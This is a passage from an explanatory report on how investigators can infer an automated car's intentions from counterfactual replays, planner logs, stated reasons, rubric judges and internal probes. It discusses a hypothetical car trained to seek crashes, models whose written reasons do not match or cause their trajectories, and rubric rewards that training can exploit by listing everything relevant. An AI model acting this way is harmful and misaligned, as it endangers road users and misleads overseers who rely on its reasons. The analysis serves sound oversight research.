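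The computation also grows quickly as features are added. Ten more yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark or whether a cyclist is present, would increase the case study's 120,000 states to about 123 million. Estimating the probabilities from random simulated runs takes less computation but is less precise. The thesis calls the case study a "toy example" and leaves learned policies in more demanding settings to future work. Policy graphs already work on real recordings, but only by reducing each scene to a few words.

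For a modern driving system, an investigator would probably have to put the whole system into a simulator, change one thing at a time and run each version repeatedly. This could answer the questions that matter most in a particular crash, such as whether the car would have stopped for the pedestrian if there had been no queue. It would not prove what the car does in every case, which soid can do for a small program.

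### Mistakes that look like intent

A faulty car can behave just like a malicious one. *Towards Responsible AI* gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80 km/h. It accelerates to 80 km/h in every 30 km/h zone, believing that it is obeying the limit. Its quotient for speeding there would be high, because the calculation does not include the car's beliefs. Under definitions of intention that do include beliefs, such as the one by Ward and colleagues, the car did not intend to speed.

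The thesis defends the result on the grounds that other road users face the same danger either way, and that speeding in every such zone is a systematic flaw rather than an accident. These are good reasons to take the car off the road, but they don't justify treating its manufacturer like one that wanted its cars to speed.

Here soid has an advantage, because the logs it starts from describe the world as the program perceived it. An investigator could ask whether the car would have slowed down if the program had received a limit of 30. If so, the fault lies in reading the sign; otherwise, the program was ignoring the limit. This advantage is lost if the investigator does not check the logs against the actual scene, because the program's decision to drive at 80 would look proper.

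The questions about the broadside crash can lead to the same confusion. Suppose a defective car ignores turn signals and tends to freeze when it reaches a junction first. It would have waited if it had arrived first, but a different signal would not have made it wait. We would expect the same answers from a car that is trying to crash. The two questions distinguish between the three cars that Judson and colleagues considered, but cannot rule out a fourth that nobody anticipated.

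Asking whether the car would also have waited with no other car approaching the junction would probably reveal which car is defective. The developers rewarded the crash-seeking car for holding back only when other cars were waiting to enter, and penalised it for stopping when there were none. It should therefore drive on at an empty junction, while the defective car would still wait.

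## Logged plans and stated reasons as evidence of intention

Investigators can sometimes work out a car's intention from its records instead of by altering the scene. Some systems store the options they were choosing between, and some produce a written reason for each choice. A planner's stored scores usually helped determine how the car moved, but a written reason may not have.

### What a planner's log can settle

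A planner that scores candidate trajectories can store every candidate and its score in each planning cycle. Take the zebra crossing with a pedestrian waiting and traffic queueing on the far side. Suppose the planner rewards progress and subtracts penalties, and the log contains these values:

| Candidate | Progress | Pedestrian penalty | Queue penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | −2 | −12 | −4 |
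| Ease off | 8 | −2 | −12 | −6 |
| Brake | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The car brakes because of the queue. Without the queue penalty, holding speed would have scored 8 and won, so on a clear road this car would not have given way to the pedestrian. Removing only the pedestrian penalty would have left holding speed with a score of −2, and the car would still have braked.

The investigator needs the separate terms for this, because the totals show only that braking won by 7 points, not which terms produced that margin. The arithmetic also holds only if the planner would have proposed the same candidates without the queue. To check that, the investigator would have to delete the queue from the logged scene and rerun the planner.

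The rest of the log helps to interpret the scores. For example, if the scene estimate omits a pedestrian, a pedestrian penalty of zero reflects a detection failure rather than a low priority.

A log does not show what its terms measure. Engineers may have called a term "pedestrian", but if a neural network computes it, the term could respond to anything upright near the kerb. The log also does not show why they set the penalty at 2. That reason is part of the design intent and is more likely to be in engineering documents, like the seven conditions for Tesla's rolling stops.

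Storage is a small obstacle, at least for short periods. A hundred candidate plans, each with five sub-scores and eight poses of three numbers, come to 2,900 numbers. If the system plans ten times a second and uses four bytes per number, it logs about 116 kilobytes a second, or 1.6 megabytes in 14 seconds.

### What the UN rules require a vehicle to record

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 include requirements for a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which records data for the ADS. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes such data as a way to assess safety performance and the causes of incidents. It adds that the system must keep the data for a defined period, give authorised parties access and prevent tampering.

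According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder stores two kinds of data. One is a list of timestamped events, such as someone switching the ADS on or off, the vehicle leaving its operational design domain, or the vehicle beginning a fallback. The other is a continuous record of the period around a triggering event such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

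Camera images were among the last details the drafters settled. An April 2026 correction to the draft UN Regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. One of several amendments proposed in May for the Global Technical Regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gave the same interval. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted revised versions of the May amendments for the June vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* confirms that the final version of Regulation No. 185 changed the recording specifications.

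In the San Francisco dragging, 14 seconds of images triggered by the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian would start about a second after she stepped onto the crossing. They would include the Nissan hitting her, the robotaxi's first stop, and about five of the seven seconds between when it moved off again and when it finally stopped. A regulator with those images would have known about the dragging, which the video shown to journalists left out.

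The school-bus violations are a harder case because they involved no collisions, so a recorder triggered only by collisions would have kept no images of them. In the Austin incident in January, the decisive evidence was the question the car sent to a remote worker and the worker's answer.

The items that GlobalAutoRegs lists do not include rejected trajectories or scores. Images and motion data let an investigator judge how the car behaved, and perhaps see what it should have detected, but the table of candidate trajectories at the zebra crossing would have to come from the manufacturer's own logs. Such a table takes up little space, so there is a good case for requiring it from any system that produces one. The rules may still change, since GlobalAutoRegs includes data storage among the subjects for the second phase of the UN work.

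### One network from images to motion

A network that turns images directly into a single trajectory has no rejected options or penalties to log, so requiring it to store candidates would achieve little. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's October 2026 paper to the UN drafting group raises this problem for end-to-end systems, mentioning limited visibility into how they decide and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident.

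According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies that responded to Japan agreed that explaining decisions and finding root causes are important. They also thought Regulation No. 185 generally works for end-to-end systems and that regulators should not treat these systems as a special case. Japan now proposes to discuss whether the regulation or its guidance needs amending.

For such a system, it may be most useful to preserve everything needed to run it again. With the exact version of the network and all the input it received, an investigator can reproduce the trajectory, then edit the pedestrian out of the images and see whether the car still stops. Fourteen seconds of video may not be enough for this. If the recorder compresses the images or leaves out a camera, the network may behave differently on the replay, and the investigator won't be able to tell whether the edit or the missing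 data caused the difference.

### Three tests of a stated reason

Some newer driving models produce text as well as a trajectory. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, describe the usual design. A large vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, does the high-level reasoning, and a much smaller "action expert" specialises in the geometry of the path. The text may run to several sentences, describing the scene and then stating what the car should do.

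Such text is tempting evidence of intention because it is already in words. But a reason can be good or bad evidence in different ways, and each needs its own test:

| Test | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is the reason true of the scene? | Compare the text with the sensor data |
| Match | Does the trajectory do what the text implies? | Compare the text with the trajectory |
| Cause | Did the reason produce the trajectory? | Change the reason and see whether the trajectory changes |

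If a model writes "a pedestrian is waiting, so I will stop" and then drives on, its description of the scene may be true, but its action doesn't match its stated plan. Huang and colleagues give an example of the opposite failure, in which the stated plan matches the turn but the reason given is a mandatory-turn sign that isn't there.

A stated reason can pass both tests without being the cause of the behaviour. At the crossing with the pedestrian and the queue, suppose the model writes "a pedestrian is waiting, so I will stop before the line", and the car stops before the line. The pedestrian is real and the trajectory matches the stated plan. The investigator then removes the queue but leaves the pedestrian, and the car drives on. This shows that the car had stopped because of the queue.

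The cause test has a complication, because "the reason" can mean the pedestrian or the sentence about the pedestrian. A sentence can report the cause of a trajectory accurately without helping to produce it, much as a speedometer reports speed. The investigator can change the scene and the text separately. With no queue present, the possible results are:

| | Editing the text changes the trajectory | Editing the text changes nothing |
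|---|---|---|
| **Removing the pedestrian changes the trajectory** | The car responds to the pedestrian, and the text plays a part | The car responds to the pedestrian, but the text is only a report |
| **Removing the pedestrian changes nothing** | The car acts on its text, but would have stopped anyway | Neither the pedestrian nor the text explains the stop |

The rows matter more than the columns for predicting what the car will do near other pedestrians. A car in the top right cell gives way, even though its text doesn't affect its driving. The columns matter to anyone who wants to control a car by monitoring or correcting its text, because that can only work if the text affects the driving.

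Editing the text needs a measure of how far the trajectory moved. A simple one is the average distance between the two versions at matching times:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t - p'_t \rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the car's planned position with the original text and $p'_t$ its position with the edited text. In the earlier example, the car approached at 10 m/s and could either hold its speed or brake at 2.5 m/s². Over eight half-second steps, those two plans are about 8 metres apart on average. If changing "a pedestrian is waiting" to "the crossing is clear" gives a $D$ near 8, the text probably decided whether the car stopped. Many of these models choose their words partly at random, so the investigator also needs to know how much the trajectory varies when nobody edits anything. If that figure is 0.3 metres and the edit gives 0.4, the text made next to no difference.

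Deleting the text altogether is a cruder test, because a model trained always to write before it plans may plan badly without any text, whatever the text would have contained. Replacing one reason with another of similar length partly avoids this problem, as does checking that a harmless rewording leaves the trajectory unchanged.

### Reasons written by someone who knows the ending

Models learn to give reasons from examples, which another model often writes. Huang and colleagues criticise a common procedure in which this "teacher" model receives a recorded scene and the path the vehicle then took, and has to explain the decision. They argue that the teacher justifies an outcome it has already been shown instead of working out from the scene what the vehicle should do.

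They compared explanations written with and without knowledge of the path, and had people rate them:

| | Teacher knew the path | Teacher did not know the path |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with severe hallucinations | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Preferred when compared in pairs | 24.0% | 60.5% |

The remaining 15.5% of comparisons were presumably ties. Knowing the path lowered the ratings mostly in scenes where the right decision depended on a difficult chain of causes, which are also the scenes where an investigator would most want a trustworthy reason.

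This would explain the invented turn sign. The teacher was given the vehicle's turn and added a sign to account for it. A driving model trained on many such examples would learn to write text that matches its trajectory, and so would do well on the match test. An investigator should therefore find out how the developers obtained their training explanations before giving a match much weight. Hiding the path from the teacher does not solve the problem, since 29% of the explanations written without it still contained severe hallucinations.

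### Right choices and good reasons

Huang and colleagues' own method keeps the future path out of the reasoning. They grouped 489,042 recorded trajectories into 8,192 typical ones and used these to build multiple-choice questions. The model receives two seconds of images from three cameras at two frames per second, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction. It then has to pick, from a set of similar-looking trajectories, the one closest to what the recorded vehicle did.

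The model answers in two turns. It first reasons about the scene and commits to a decision, such as slowing for a pedestrian, without seeing any options. It then receives the options and picks the one that best carries out that decision. Without extra training, Qwen3-VL-8B, the larger of two models tested, chose correctly 56.6% of the time this way, compared with 28.1% when it received the options at the start. The smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 34.0% to 65.6%.

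Such large gains suggest that the written decision influences the choice of trajectory, but they do not fully establish it. The model still has the first turn's images in the second turn, so it could choose a trajectory directly from those and ignore what it wrote. Replacing the written decision with a different one before revealing the options would show whether the decision affects the choice.

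They then trained both models by trial and error with different rewards. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored the reasoning for "causal faithfulness", where higher is better. The test used 500 demanding scenes:

| Reward during training | 8B: correct choices | 8B: faithfulness | 4B: correct choices | 4B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6% | 0.431 | 65.6% | 0.738 |
| Correct choice only | 76.4% | 0.442 | 79.0% | 0.805 |
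| Correct choice and a general rubric | 75.2% | 0.580 | 79.4% | 0.819 |
| Correct choice and a rubric for each scene | 77.9% | 0.658 | 82.2% | 0.822 |

Rewarding correct choices improved the 8B model's choices by nearly 20 percentage points but left its reasoning score almost unchanged, so its stated reasons probably don't explain the improvement. In the 4B model, by contrast, most of the gain in faithfulness came from the reward for correct choices, and the rubrics added little.

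In another experiment, they trained the 8B model to imitate reasoning written by the 397B model, but gave it no practice in matching a decision to a trajectory. Its faithfulness score rose to 0.925, but it chose correctly only 68.2% of the time. The version rewarded only for correct choices chose correctly more often, with a faithfulness score less than half as high. Well-rated reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will pick the right trajectory.

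"Faithfulness" also has a narrower meaning here than the word suggests. People rated the faithfulness of the teachers' explanations on grounding in the scene, absence of hallucination, specificity and causal coherence. These criteria mostly belong to the truth test, and an explanation can do well on all four even if the reasons it gives did not produce the trajectory. The "correct" choice is the one closest to what the recorded vehicle did, so a model could lose marks for stopping fully where a human driver rolled through.

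### Grading reasons with a rubric

Reading thousands of explanations takes people a long time, so developers use models as judges. In Huang and colleagues' method, a vision-language model looks at each scene once and writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. During training, a judge that receives only the rubric and the text marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct choice}] \times \frac{\sum_k w_k b_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

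where $b_k$ is 1 if the text meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The first factor is 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise, so a wrong choice earns nothing however good the reasoning.

Suppose the rubric for the zebra crossing gives 3 points for mentioning the pedestrian, 2 for mentioning the queue and 1 for concluding that the car must stop before the line. A text that mentions the pedestrian and the stop earns 4 of the 6 points, or 0.67. If it also invents a mandatory-turn sign, it still earns 0.67, because all the weights are positive and no criterion covers invented signs. The judge receives no images, so it can't check whether the sign exists. Huang and colleagues chose a text-only judge because it is much cheaper to run and keeps the evaluation focused on the reasoning, but it depends entirely on what the rubric's author thought to include.

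A text that mentions the pedestrian, the queue and the stop gets the highest score, but it is the least useful to an investigator trying to work out whether the pedestrian or the queue made the car stop. Training with such a reward encourages a model to list everything relevant in the scene, whether or not it affected the trajectory.

A judge that sees the images could catch the invented sign if it recognises signs reliably. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the judge using the general rubric saw the images, and it gave the 8B model a lower faithfulness score than the text-only judge did. The two judges also used different rubrics, so the lower score can't be attributed to the images alone.

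The judges also have a lot in common with the models they grade. One Qwen model wrote the rubrics and applied them during training, and another assigned the final scores. The second also wrote the reasoning that the imitating model learned from, so that model's score of 0.925 partly measures how closely it resembles the judge's own work. Huang and colleagues report strong agreement between this judge and human annotators, which is reassuring about the scores in general. The agreement would be more reassuring if the annotators could not tell which texts came from models trained on the judge's reasoning.

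### Judging whether a car did what its passenger asked

Evaluators can compare a car's trajectory with a passenger's instruction, which is independent of the text the car produces. *From Human Intention to Action Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intention-Drive, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a request in ordinary language into a suitable trajectory. One example is a request to park next to the building on the right-hand side of the road. The benchmark uses 1,359 recorded scenarios for training and 600 for testing.

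The usual measure, distance from the recorded path, works badly for such requests. It ranks a car that stays within a metre of the path but stops in the traffic lane above one that parks five metres further along the same building, even though only the second has done what the passenger wanted. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose an Intent Success Rate, which measures whether the trajectory achieves the passenger's goal. They report that existing approaches perform poorly on the benchmark. This is probably because driving models trained on a fixed set of question templates become worse at interpreting free-form instructions.

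A vision-language model could judge success across large numbers of drives from images and a drawing of the trajectory. It would accept the many different paths that a distance measure rejects. But it may confuse one building with another, and if the driving model is built on a similar network, both may make the same mistake and the judge will wrongly record a success. It may also focus so much on the request that it overlooks a pedestrian. Whether the car did what the passenger asked and whether it gave way need separate verdicts, because a passenger can ask for something that breaks a rule.

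The instructions have the same hindsight problem, because a vision-language model wrote them from the recorded scene and the vehicle's movements. Each one therefore fits what the vehicle did. The same kind of model then checked them for consistency, and people corrected the ones it flagged. Suppose that in 400 of the 600 test scenarios, a car would have done the same thing without an instruction. A model that ignored its passenger's instructions could then succeed 67% of the time.

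An evaluator can test whether a passenger's request affected what the car did by changing the request and keeping the scene the same. If the car parks by the building even when asked to drive past it, then parking there when asked to is no evidence that it was following the request.

### Reading a network's internal activity

A network's text may leave out what moved the car, but its internal activity cannot, because the trajectory is computed from it. The difficulty is interpretation. One general technique is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a single fact from the activity. An investigator runs the driving network on many scenes, stores its internal numbers $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

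$$w \cdot h + b$$

is positive when a pedestrian is waiting and negative when nobody is. If this works on new scenes, the network's activity contains information about waiting pedestrians.

It does not follow that the planner uses the information. A network could represent the pedestrian clearly and still stop only for the queue. The investigator can test for this by changing the activity just enough to leave the probe undecided:

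$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The rest of the network then computes a trajectory from $h'$. If the car no longer stops, the activity that was changed had contributed to the stop. This resembles editing the stated reason, but it also works on networks that produce no text.

If every scene with a pedestrian also has a queue, the weights may detect the queue instead, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that the car was responding to the pedestrian. The set of scenes therefore has to include some with only a pedestrian and some with only a queue. Even then, the change may disturb other information that the network stores in the same numbers. As a control, the investigator can make an equally large change in an unrelated direction and check that the car still stops.

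Planners such as *CLOVER* predict sub-scores from an internal description of the scene, which is something like having built-in probes. These sub-scores have the advantage that the planner uses them to choose a trajectory. A developer could add a sub-score for giving way to pedestrians and log it for every candidate trajectory, which would again provide a table of penalties like the one in the zebra crossing example. The investigator would still have to check that the new sub-score responds to pedestrians and not to queues.
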